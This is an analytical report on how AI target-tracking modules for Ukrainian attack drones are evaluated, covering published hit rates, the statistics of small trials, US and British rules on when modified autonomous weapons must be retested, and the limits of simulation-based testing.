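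Several companies sell a tracking module that drone makers or military units can add to a remotely piloted drone. The operator picks a target in the video and switches the module on. If the radio link then fails, the module keeps the drone heading for the target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that Ukraine says a person must make every decision to strike. In US policy, that human decision is roughly what separates a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one.

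### Why Ukraine wanted such a small step

Jammers drown out the radio signals that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports statistics that Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept during six months on a Ukrainian drone crew. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of the crew's sorties, and Ukrainian jammers and interference from other drones each ended about 3 per cent more. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends, when the pilot most needs it.

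The module also reduces the skill a pilot needs. Jajcay describes a standard pilot course that took about five weeks and left graduates still needing practice at the front. Learning to use the autonomous functions takes less than a day, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews.

A commander can easily justify buying a cheap target-tracking module on thin evidence, because a small improvement in the hit rate covers its cost. A sortie costs about $500 in materiel, and the cheapest modules cost about $50. If a crew hits 43 per cent of the time, as Jajcay's did, the module pays for itself once the rate reaches about 47 per cent.

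In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using the technology at scale by June 2025, but that finding is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. Janes (2026) reports that manufacturers began delivering another 50,000 drones with AI functions in July 2026, paid for by Germany.

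Even so, 50,000 is under 2 per cent of the roughly 3 million FPV drones that ISW estimates Ukraine made in 2025. DroneXL (2026) says this kind of guidance was standard across the FPV fleet by October 2025, which looks overstated. Many units dealt with jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead. These make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

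### The published hit rates

Jajcay's count, the most carefully defined, covers drones without a module. A sortie counted as a success only if the drone reached the target, identified it correctly, hit it and exploded. By that standard, 43 per cent succeeded. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the crew turned down because of weather, faults or interference.

The best-known comparison comes from CSIS, which gives success rates of 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. People from several military organisations and companies agreed with these figures, but their agreement doesn't replace a count of results, and some of them sell the product. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, an official told Reuters that most units started from a higher rate of 30 to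 50 per cent in 2024, and only predicted that AI would raise it to about 80 per cent.

Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, cites two small samples from the French newspaper Le Monde, both for the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The company's chief executive told Litnarovych that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective.

| Result | Who counted | What counted as success | Aborted flights |
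|---|---|---|---|
| 43% without a module | Jajcay, for one crew | Drone reached, identified and hit the target, and exploded | Left out; 20–30% with them included |
| 30–50% without, as low as 10% for new pilots | An official, in The Christian Science Monitor; method not given | Hitting the target, not defined further | Not stated |
| 10–20% without, 70–80% with | No count; interviewees agreed with CSIS on the figures | Landing within a "reasonable radius" | Not stated |
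| 10 of 10 with | A front-line unit's trial, in Velhan | Hitting the designated target | Not stated |
| About half of 20 with | A brigade's drone pilot, in Velhan | A "successful" strike, not defined | Not stated |
| 2–4 times as effective with | The maker, in Litnarovych | Not defined | Not stated |

A multiple is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A crew can improve fourfold only if it starts at 25 per cent or lower, and Jajcay's crew started too high to improve even two and a half times.

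Jajcay's figures allow a rough check on the 70 to 80 per cent. Jamming and interference ended about 37 per cent of sorties. If a module had saved all of those, and their warheads had failed as often as on the crew's other sorties, the success rate would have risen from 43 to about 73 per cent. So the CSIS range is believable, but this estimate assumes that the link always fails after the operator has picked a target, which is not always so. A module cannot track a target that nobody has chosen, and ISW cites the head of a Ukrainian drone maker, who said in 2024 that Russian jamming along the front line made it hard to stay connected to drones upon launch. On the other hand, a module might correct some of the pilots' steering errors, which the estimate ignores.

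### What ten attempts can prove

Suppose a unit tries a new module ten times and gets seven hits. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a true hit rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. With a true rate of 35 per cent, the unit would get seven or more hits in about one set of ten trials in 40, and with a true rate of 93 per cent it would get seven or fewer about as often. The unit therefore can't rule out that its true hit rate with the module is lower than the rate Jajcay's crew achieved without one.

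The same calculation gives 69 to 100 per cent for the TFL-1's ten hits in ten, and 27 to 73 per cent for ten hits in 20. If the true hit rate had been the same in both sets of flights, results this uneven would occur only about once in 90 times. The conditions probably differed, as would be expected with one set flown in a trial and the other in combat. I would give more weight to the combat result, but not much to either.

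A unit would need about 80 attempts to estimate a 70 per cent hit rate to within 10 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 70 per cent, it would need about 42 flights with the module and 42 without. A $50 module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 43 to 47 per cent. Confirming a gain that small would take about 2,100 flights with the module and 2,100 without, so a module can be worth buying long before tests can show that it works.

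### Which targets get the module

More flights won't make the comparison between drones with and without the module fair if crews use the two kinds on different targets. Suppose ordinary drones hit 60 per cent of easy targets and 10 per cent of heavily jammed ones, and the module raises those rates to 70 and 40 per cent. A crew that saves its modules for jammed targets might send 80 of 100 module drones against them, but 20 of 100 ordinary drones, and use the rest on easy targets. The module drones would then hit 46 per cent of their targets and the ordinary ones 50 per cent, so the module would appear to lower the hit rate. If the crew did the reverse, the module drones would hit 64 per cent and the ordinary ones 20 per cent, and the module would appear to triple the hit rate.

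Both habits are plausible. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker, told Reuters that its software allowed strikes on jammer-protected targets that had not been worth attacking before. But most of the targets Jajcay's crew attacked had already been hit by another weapon, and a damaged vehicle that can't move is easy to track.

The crew could solve this by choosing the target first and then drawing lots for which drone to send. While modules are scarce, the unit would lose little by doing this, because most of its drones have to fly without a module anyway.

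Hit rates are also uncertain because crews can't always see the result of a strike. The module matters most when the link fails, and the video may fail with it. NORDA's chief operating officer said the company could not always confirm strikes visually for this reason. If 100 flights produced 40 confirmed hits, 20 confirmed misses and 40 unknown results, the hit rate would be 67 per cent without the unknowns, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. A second drone can watch the strike, but it may not show the full effect. In a strike described in the AI Incident Database, a second drone watched a semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone hit a building, but nobody could tell whether the explosion had harmed the soldiers inside.

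### No lasting baseline

Auto GCAS's testers worked with a known aircraft, the F-16, but testers have no such baseline for cheap drones. *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that Ukrainian forces used 400 types in a single month. OSW (2025) found that the number of new companies in the industry rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024. Jajcay describes single units getting drones from many suppliers, each of which builds them differently. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's crew received had a fault that stopped them taking off.

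NORDA calls its module universal and says it works with most platforms. That may be true in the sense that the module connects and runs. But another company told CSIS that each new drone model needs manual adjustment and that fitting its kit takes several weeks to a month, which suggests that performance on one model does not automatically carry over to another. Testing one version of the software with 80 flights on each of 400 drone types would use up 32,000 drones, worth about $16 million.

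Drones of the same type can differ too, if the maker changes its camera supplier between batches. Suppose the module hits 90 per cent of the time with one camera and 50 per cent with the other, and each camera is used in half the batches. If testers took 80 drones from one batch, they would get a result near 90 or 50 per cent, with no sign of the other figure. Testing eight drones from each of ten batches would give an estimate within about 15 points of the 70 per cent average, and would probably show that the hit rate varies between batches.

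CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain the tracking models on new footage because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A unit that makes 20 flights before the next update can estimate its hit rate only to within about 20 percentage points. Twenty brigades that each made 20 flights and pooled their results could estimate it to within about 5 points, provided they used the same software version and recorded results in the same way.

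Some failures of target tracking are already known. In January 2024, according to ISW, footage showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. Another told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a gust near the ground can carry the drone off course, and that the algorithm can't initiate a second pass. These reports give testers conditions to test, though newer versions may have fixed some of the problems.

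In 2024 the alternative to a tracking module was a radio-controlled drone without one, which jamming could bring down. By 2026 many units could also use a drone controlled through a cable. Jamming doesn't affect these drones, but the cable can snag, and in 2025 it roughly doubled the price. A fair test today would compare the module with both alternatives.

### How Ukraine approves modules

Ukraine's main formal step is codification, which gives a product an official catalogue entry in line with NATO standards. RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* explains that units can then order the product through state procurement platforms. Smith (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that a drone with a built-in TFL-1 module was codified in April 2026, which made large purchases possible. The Ministry of Defence had already certified the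 module itself. Velhan reports that about 20 brigades were using it but does not say what tests it had to pass.

The ministry approved 140 drone designs in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. At that pace, it can check that a drone flies and matches its description, but it probably cannot measure each design's hit rate.

The ministry tests image recognition more systematically. Its Avengers team, which develops AI for analysing drone footage, keeps a validation dataset separate from its training images. According to CSIS, the set can include a tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net, and it lets the team measure false positives. Approved drone makers can train their own models in the same protected environment. These tests cover only one component, so a model that recognises every tank in the dataset could still lose track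 of one when the drone shakes in the wind.

A more complete trial combined range testing with a real mission. In 2024 Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew against seven jammers at once at a Ukrainian test range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it found an air defence battery. Testing at the range first is sensible because engineers can investigate failures there before the drone faces the enemy. However, the V-BAT returns with its data, unlike an FPV drone.

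### What combat records leave out

Combat has exposed faults in drones built to peacetime requirements. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies, and it struggled against Russian jamming. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned in the X2's successor. Testers on a range can reproduce known jammers, but they can't easily reproduce an enemy trying something new or a crew that hasn't slept. Front-line feedback can replace a good deal of the range testing meant to find such faults.

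Combat reports are a much poorer record of harm to the wrong people than of hits on targets. A hit rate of 80 per cent does not show where the other 20 per cent of drones went. The drone destroys itself and any data stored on board, the crew may have lost the video feed, and the place it hit is often in enemy hands. Commanders also have more reason to investigate why a drone missed a tank than why it damaged a house.

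Live video should in principle help operators spare civilians, as ISW points out, although Russian pilots have often attacked them deliberately. Once the link is lost, even a careful operator can't call off the attack if civilians come into view. The module may also shift the aim. A pilot told Reuters that if the chosen point is slightly off a car, the software, trained on images of vehicles, moves the aim onto the car. This helps if the car is the intended target, but testers should check what happens when a civilian car is closer to the chosen point than the military one, or passes in front of it.

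Wreckage can provide some of the missing information. Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in the remains of a Russian drone that killed three people, reportedly after choosing its own target (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Ukrainian makers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, which would also make it harder for outside investigators to work out why a Ukrainian drone hit the wrong target.

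A module built to keep a drone flying through jamming also increases the risk to friendly troops. Jajcay saw Ukrainian infantry switch on portable jammers whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. This wasted Ukrainian drones, but it also gave soldiers some protection against a pilot's mistake. The module removes much of that protection, and measuring the hit rate would not show this.

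By the rule of three, testers would need to observe the outcomes of about 3,000 flights without an error to show that a module strikes the wrong object less than once in 1,000 flights. Combat provides enough flights, but testers can't observe enough of the outcomes. On a test range, they could observe every outcome by flying unarmed drones that break off just before impact. They could use decoy vehicles and dummies standing in for civilians, and cut the radio link at different moments. Because the drones would survive, testers could reuse them and would need far fewer than 3,000.

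## Rules on when a modified system must be tested again

Three Pentagon documents affect how much new testing an existing drone needs if an American unit adds a tracking module to it. Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomy in weapons. Manual 5000.101 gives operational testers procedures for systems that use AI or act autonomously. The September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing offers non-binding advice. Each document applies only to certain categories of system, so the testing a retrofitted system needs depends heavily on how the Pentagon classifies it.

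### Who selects the target

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, whose attacks a person can stop but does not have to start.

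A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator decides which target to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the second on what someone intends it to do, which is much harder for testers to measure. A drone could therefore fit both if its software can pick targets but its operators always pick them. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if it has any mode intended for autonomous use, which settles some of these cases.

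The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must keep each engagement within the intended time and area, or else end it or request operator input. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the programme must have a test plan.

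Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research. At that stage the officials need plans and also results, including tests under realistic conditions, a completed legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Department of Defense explicitly requires both reviews for a modification that turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one. An autonomous weapon that has already passed needs them again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't specify how much change is substantial, but the comparison is with the version that officials approved, so small updates count together, provided someone keeps track of the total.

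Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers

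The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text catalogued in AGORA, would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers.

Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology research, according to Breaking Defense. The X-62A could therefore keep flying AI agents without a senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refuses to discuss the process for any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the reviews to anything else.

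### One new transition

The directive's retest rule applies once a weapon has finished initial operational testing. Any later change must go through "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers also have to look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable or set of variables that describes the system's status, and a state transition matrix records which states can lead to which others. If the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) directs it, each new or revised state gets its own tailored testing. A change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system.

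A hypothetical weapon has three states: search, track and engage. The operator picks a target while the weapon is searching. The weapon then tracks the target and attacks when it comes within range. An update allows the weapon to return directly to tracking if it loses its target during an attack.

| From | To search | To track | To engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes, when the operator picks a target | No |
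| Track | Yes, if it loses the target | – | Yes, when in range |
| Engage | Yes, when the attack ends | Before the update no, afterwards yes | – |

The update adds no states, and the existing three (search, track and engage) may each work exactly as before. But the old weapon had to return to search and wait for the operator before a second attack, while the new one can alternate between tracking and engaging without operator input. If it locks on to a different vehicle the second time, it has selected a target itself. Changing a single entry could therefore move the weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous and trigger both senior reviews.

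The change also gives testers more sequences to consider. Starting from search, the number of possible sequences of ten transitions rises from 16 in the old weapon to 89 in the new one, so testing the new transition by itself may not be enough.

If the update had instead added a fourth state, such as circling while waiting for permission, testers would at least have had to examine how the weapon behaves in that state. Other changes are easier to miss. If engineers let the weapon attack at 70 per cent confidence instead of 90, it will attack more often and probably make more mistakes, even though the matrix will have the same entries. Testers could call this a revised state, but the definition is loose enough that programme managers short of time could disagree.

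### What operational testers must do

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, took effect in December 2024 and covers systems with or without weapons. Operational testers have to evaluate the AI inside the complete system, together with its users. They measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how fast it responds. They also test whether users can predict its actions, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time to prevent harm. Hawley found that Patriot had not been tested for users' ability to react in time before 2003.

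Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data, because a model can score well on familiar images and fail on new ones. For each test, testers record the model's version, its training date and how any changes relate to earlier results.

The programme manager must write down in advance what will trigger new operational testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan to monitor the system for changes. The manual sets no thresholds, and good ones are hard to write. A trigger that works for a whole fleet may be nearly useless for a handful of trucks, which cover fewer miles. Suppose a following truck needed one takeover per 500 miles in testing, and the manager wants to retest if that rate doubles. At the original rate, the truck should need about four takeovers in 2,000 miles of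 service. If the threshold is nine takeovers, chance alone will trigger a retest about 2 per cent of the time, but a real doubling will go unnoticed about 59 per cent of the time. With 10,000 miles and a threshold of 30 takeovers, the false-alarm rate is about the same, but the chance of missing a doubling falls to about 4 per cent.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. The agents that flew the X-62A's dogfights were trained with reinforcement learning. If the Air Force put such an agent into service, its operational testers would understand the agent less than any other part of the system, and the manual would have no procedures for testing it.

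### The gap in the guidebook

The guidebook is for independent government teams that do developmental testing. It recommends breaking a mission into tasks, testing them repeatedly as the design grows, and certifying the system task by task. It also recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. For a retrofit, the assurance case would show which of the old claims relied on a driver or pilot. The Department of Defense wants testing to continue after the military accepts a system, and this includes commercial technology adapted mainly for military use.

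However, many retrofits fall under one or both of the guidebook's exclusions, which cover automatic systems without complex rules and automated tasks in human-operated systems. The exclusions keep the guidebook to a manageable length and focused on its main problem, the absence of a human operator. Excluded systems are still subject to ordinary testing, but a team adding one function to a crewed vehicle has to work out for itself how to test a handover or a nuisance activation, as the F-16 team did in 2009.

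### Four retrofits under the rules

The table shows how the three documents would apply if the US armed forces were today adding functions like those in the earlier cases.

| Added function | Senior reviews | Directive's testing rules | Manual 5000.101 | Guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision recovery on a crewed fighter | No | Disputable | Disputable | Probably excluded |
| Automatic firing mode in a crewed air defence battery | Exempt if used for local defence against materiel | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
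| Following mode on an unarmed truck, cab empty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same truck with a soldier at the wheel | No | No | Probably | Disputable |
| Tracker for a target that an operator picked | No | Yes | Yes, if it uses supervised learning | Probably |

Auto GCAS never selects a target, so it needs no senior review. Whether the retest rule applies to it depends on what counts as the weapon system. The directive covers functions in armed aircraft with a pilot aboard. On a broad reading, an F-16 carrying homing missiles is a semi-autonomous weapon, and new software that can operate its controls is a change to that weapon. On a narrow reading, only the missiles and their targeting equipment count. The manual is no clearer, because it defines autonomous systems as able to decide without human intervention but adds that they are "typically uncrewed".

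The air defence battery's automatic mode is plainly autonomous, but it may qualify for an exemption. An incoming ballistic missile is materiel, and a staffed base is an installation. It is less clear whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel, or whether a battery protecting a whole region is providing local defence. Commanders also need specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. A change of mission like Patriot's can therefore trigger a review even if no one changes the software.

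The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so neither its senior reviews nor its retest rule applies to the truck, although a heavy truck can easily kill someone. If the Army put the same kit on a rocket launcher, the directive's testing rules could apply because the launcher is armed, even though the driving software would be no more dangerous than on the truck.

Adding a tracker can bring a drone under the directive for the first time. Munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, are exempt, so an ordinary attack drone arguably falls outside the directive. With a tracker, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and needs the directive's full testing, but no senior review. That classification is clear only while the drone stays on the target the operator chose. If it hits another vehicle by mistake, officials could still treat it as a semi-autonomous weapon and call the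 hit an unintended engagement. But a drone designed to find a substitute target is an autonomous weapon.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the definition to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that proposal, installing such software in a headquarters would be a weapons retrofit even if every missile and drone stayed the same.

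### Britain starts from the technology

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout defence, armed or not, for as long as it is in use. Riskier uses need higher-level approval.

The main British policy covers a following truck that uses machine learning to spot obstacles, even though the truck carries no weapon, which closes one gap in American policy. But a policy based on AI is a poor fit for a function made of hand-written rules, such as automatic ground collision avoidance, which may have just as much control over the vehicle. The two countries are closer on weapons. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

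### Orders to move faster

Since 2025 the US government has issued a series of orders to field autonomous systems sooner. The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* cites several from that year, including an April order to reform acquisition, a June order to buy and train with low-cost American drones, and a July memorandum on drones from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

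The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

In the meantime, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November set October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the armed forces, careers in robotics, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing. Vincent (2026) also reports, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that another memorandum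 that autumn was meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Some of those weapons could also qualify for the directive's exemption for local defence.

The official case for speed is that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals kept deploying their own autonomous systems. However, in the same memorandum, the White House requires rigorous testing of AI, plans a national security test range, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

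A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego replied in a letter to Hegseth, warning that a rushed update could shorten testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians (Gallego 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights.

Neither the memorandum nor the letter gives figures for how long the reviews take or how many accidents they have prevented. The cases offer some support to both sides. Delay can lead to deaths, as when two F-16 pilots died in late 2014 while the Air Force was starting to install a system that might have saved them. The Patriot shootdowns, however, followed years of warnings about poor IFF performance that nobody had acted on, and more testing would not have helped unless someone had the authority to insist on a fix. The argument for speed is strongest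 for a function like Auto GCAS, which was designed to leave the pilot no worse off when it fails to act, and weaker for a weapon whose errors kill people who had no say in the risk.

### Who decides on a retest

The directive leaves many decisions about retesting to DOT&E, which is independent of the armed services. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own test agencies, so the order did not end operational testing.

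It did leave DOT&E with fewer people to check the services' work. If 200 weapon systems each received a software update every month, DOT&E would have 2,400 updates a year to consider, or about one a week for each person in the office. Someone would have to find out whether each update had added a state or changed a transition, then decide whether the evidence from the last test still applied. The office could leave most of those decisions to the services, but a service under orders to field weapons quickly has a reason to conclude that an update changed nothing important.

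## Whether simulation can keep pace with the testing required

Officials would have less reason to skip a retest if it took a day instead of a season. Simulation is the most promising way to make retests that quick. A computer can run a test in seconds that would take an hour on a range, and it avoids the risk of injury from a real crash. Whether simulation can keep up with the testing required depends on how many tests an added function needs and how many real measurements engineers need before they can trust the simulated ones.

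### How fast the number of tests grows

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense lists ten weather factors that can affect an autonomous system: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. Testing each at five levels gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Adding two more conditions at five levels each, such as the type of ground and the number of pedestrians, raises the total to 244,140,625. The Department expects the total to reach billions or trillions once testers add terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces.

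If each test takes ten minutes, one vehicle would need about 186 years of non-stop driving to cover the ten weather factors. A thousand computers, each running the simulation 100 times faster than real time, would finish in about 16 hours. But this 100,000-fold increase offsets only about seven extra factors, which multiply the number of tests by 5⁷, or 78,125. With 17 factors, the same computers would need about 145 years.

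Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run. The standard way is a designed experiment, in which each run provides information about several conditions at once. For ten conditions at five levels each, 50 well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels, such as low sun with a strong wind, and so every two-condition combination that might cause a failure. Some failures require three conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and a dark vehicle. There are 15,000 possible triples, and 50 runs can include at most 6,000 of them, so testers would miss at least 60 per cent.

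### The zero-failure formula

Testers also need to know how many clean trials would justify claiming a low failure rate. Suppose a function fails in a proportion p of encounters. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a function failing at rate p would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

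(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. The rule of three used for the ships and drones approximates the formula behind these figures, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A single failure raises the first requirement from 299 trials to 473.

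The number of combinations does not appear in the formula, so the same 299 trials are enough for ten conditions or 20, provided that testers draw them at random from the situations the function will meet in service. However, the result is an average failure rate. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 encounters and always causes a crash would add only 0.01 percentage points to that rate, and 299 trials would probably not include it.

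The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout. If a team runs all 299 trials on one track on one sunny afternoon, they amount to a single test of how the system handles weather. Making the trials a random sample of future use is even harder, because nobody knows where the next war will be.

Software updates violate the assumption that the system stays the same during testing. At four live trials a day, 299 trials take about 75 days, so monthly updates will have changed the software twice before testers finish. Changes can also come much faster than that, as on the X-62A, where engineers could change an agent within hours.

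Trials of the old version still provide some evidence about the new one. If engineers can justify counting each as half a new trial, they need only 150 new ones. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which can give earlier results this reduced weight. But engineers have to base the weight on what the update changed, which is fairly easy to determine for a rewritten menu and very hard for a retrained neural network, where small changes can affect every decision.

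### What each kind of test can show

In a faster-than-real-time simulation, the added function and the world around it are both software. The Department of Defense expects to use high-performance computers to examine trillions of scenarios this way. Such simulation is the best tool for testing how decision rules behave across many conditions, but it provides no evidence about how a real camera performs in rain or whether the vehicle's own computer is fast enough.

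To test the computer, engineers load the function onto the processor the vehicle will carry and connect it to a simulator running in real time. If the processor takes 0.2 seconds longer than the developer's workstation to decide on a swerve, a truck moving at 15 m/s travels another three metres before swerving. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, stress that the simulator must respond to the function's decisions. If engineers only replay recorded data, a bad decision doesn't change the situation the function faces next.

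Testers can also operate the real vehicle against simulated opponents. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called TACE that does this for drones. A ground station sends a drone in flight the positions of simulated aircraft, and the drone's software reacts as if they were there. A separate onboard watchdog processor takes control if the drone leaves its permitted area or flies too close to another aircraft. Testers can therefore confront a real aircraft with a large enemy force without putting anything else in the air. But the software receives the opponents' positions as data, so the test bypasses the sensors that would have to find them.

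Automated search chooses each run using the results of earlier ones. Suppose testers want to find, to the nearest km/h, the speed between 0 and 100 km/h above which a truck can no longer avoid a wall. Trying every speed takes about 100 runs, while repeatedly halving the range takes seven. Search tools do this across many conditions, looking for places where a small change alters the outcome. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, argue that people can't write enough scenarios by hand for defence systems, so search software has to generate them. They work at fortiss, a German research institute that offers engineering tools for this field, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

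A search can find faults but can't measure how common they are, because it selects runs that are likely to fail rather than a random sample. If 400 of 1,000 runs fail, testers can't infer a 40 per cent failure rate, and if none fail, they can't use the zero-failure formula.

Testers can fly the software on a stand-in aircraft before they risk the intended aircraft, or before it exists. The Department of Defense suggests starting with a simple simulated aircraft, then moving to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then to a fighter such as the X-62A. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Navy used an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, as a stand-in over a sea range in California on 10 September 2026. New software turned a plan written by human mission planners into instructions that the MQ-20 carried out. The demonstration is evidence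 that this conversion works on a real aircraft, but not of how well the Navy's future carrier drones, with different sensors and handling, would fly the same plan.

Stand-ins are less necessary for retrofits because the vehicle already exists and its handling is known. They help mainly when the retrofit changes the vehicle greatly, as with the Black Hawk whose cockpit was removed, or when a unit can't spare a vehicle.

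### One function through the test cycle

The Department of Defense recommends a cycle of doing many quick, rough runs, then a few accurate ones, then fixing the simulator wherever the results disagree. The hypothetical army truck with the automatic evasive turn can illustrate this cycle, using invented numbers.

Testers start with one component, the camera and its obstacle-detection software. At 15 m/s, the truck has to detect an obstacle at least 25 metres away, because it travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay and another 17 while moving two metres sideways at 3 m/s². The testers simulate all 9,765,625 combinations of ten conditions. The simulated camera detects the obstacle from more than 40 metres in 90 per cent of them, and from less than 15 metres in 7 per cent. In the other 3 per cent, about 293,000 combinations, the detection distance falls between 15 and 40 metres, and a modest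 error in the simulator could change whether the truck detects the obstacle in time.

The testers then choose 40 of these borderline combinations to try with a real truck and a foam obstacle. They learn more from these tests because the results are uncertain. In information theory, a test with an even chance of passing provides one bit of information, about 12 times as much as the 0.08 bits from a test with a 99 per cent chance.

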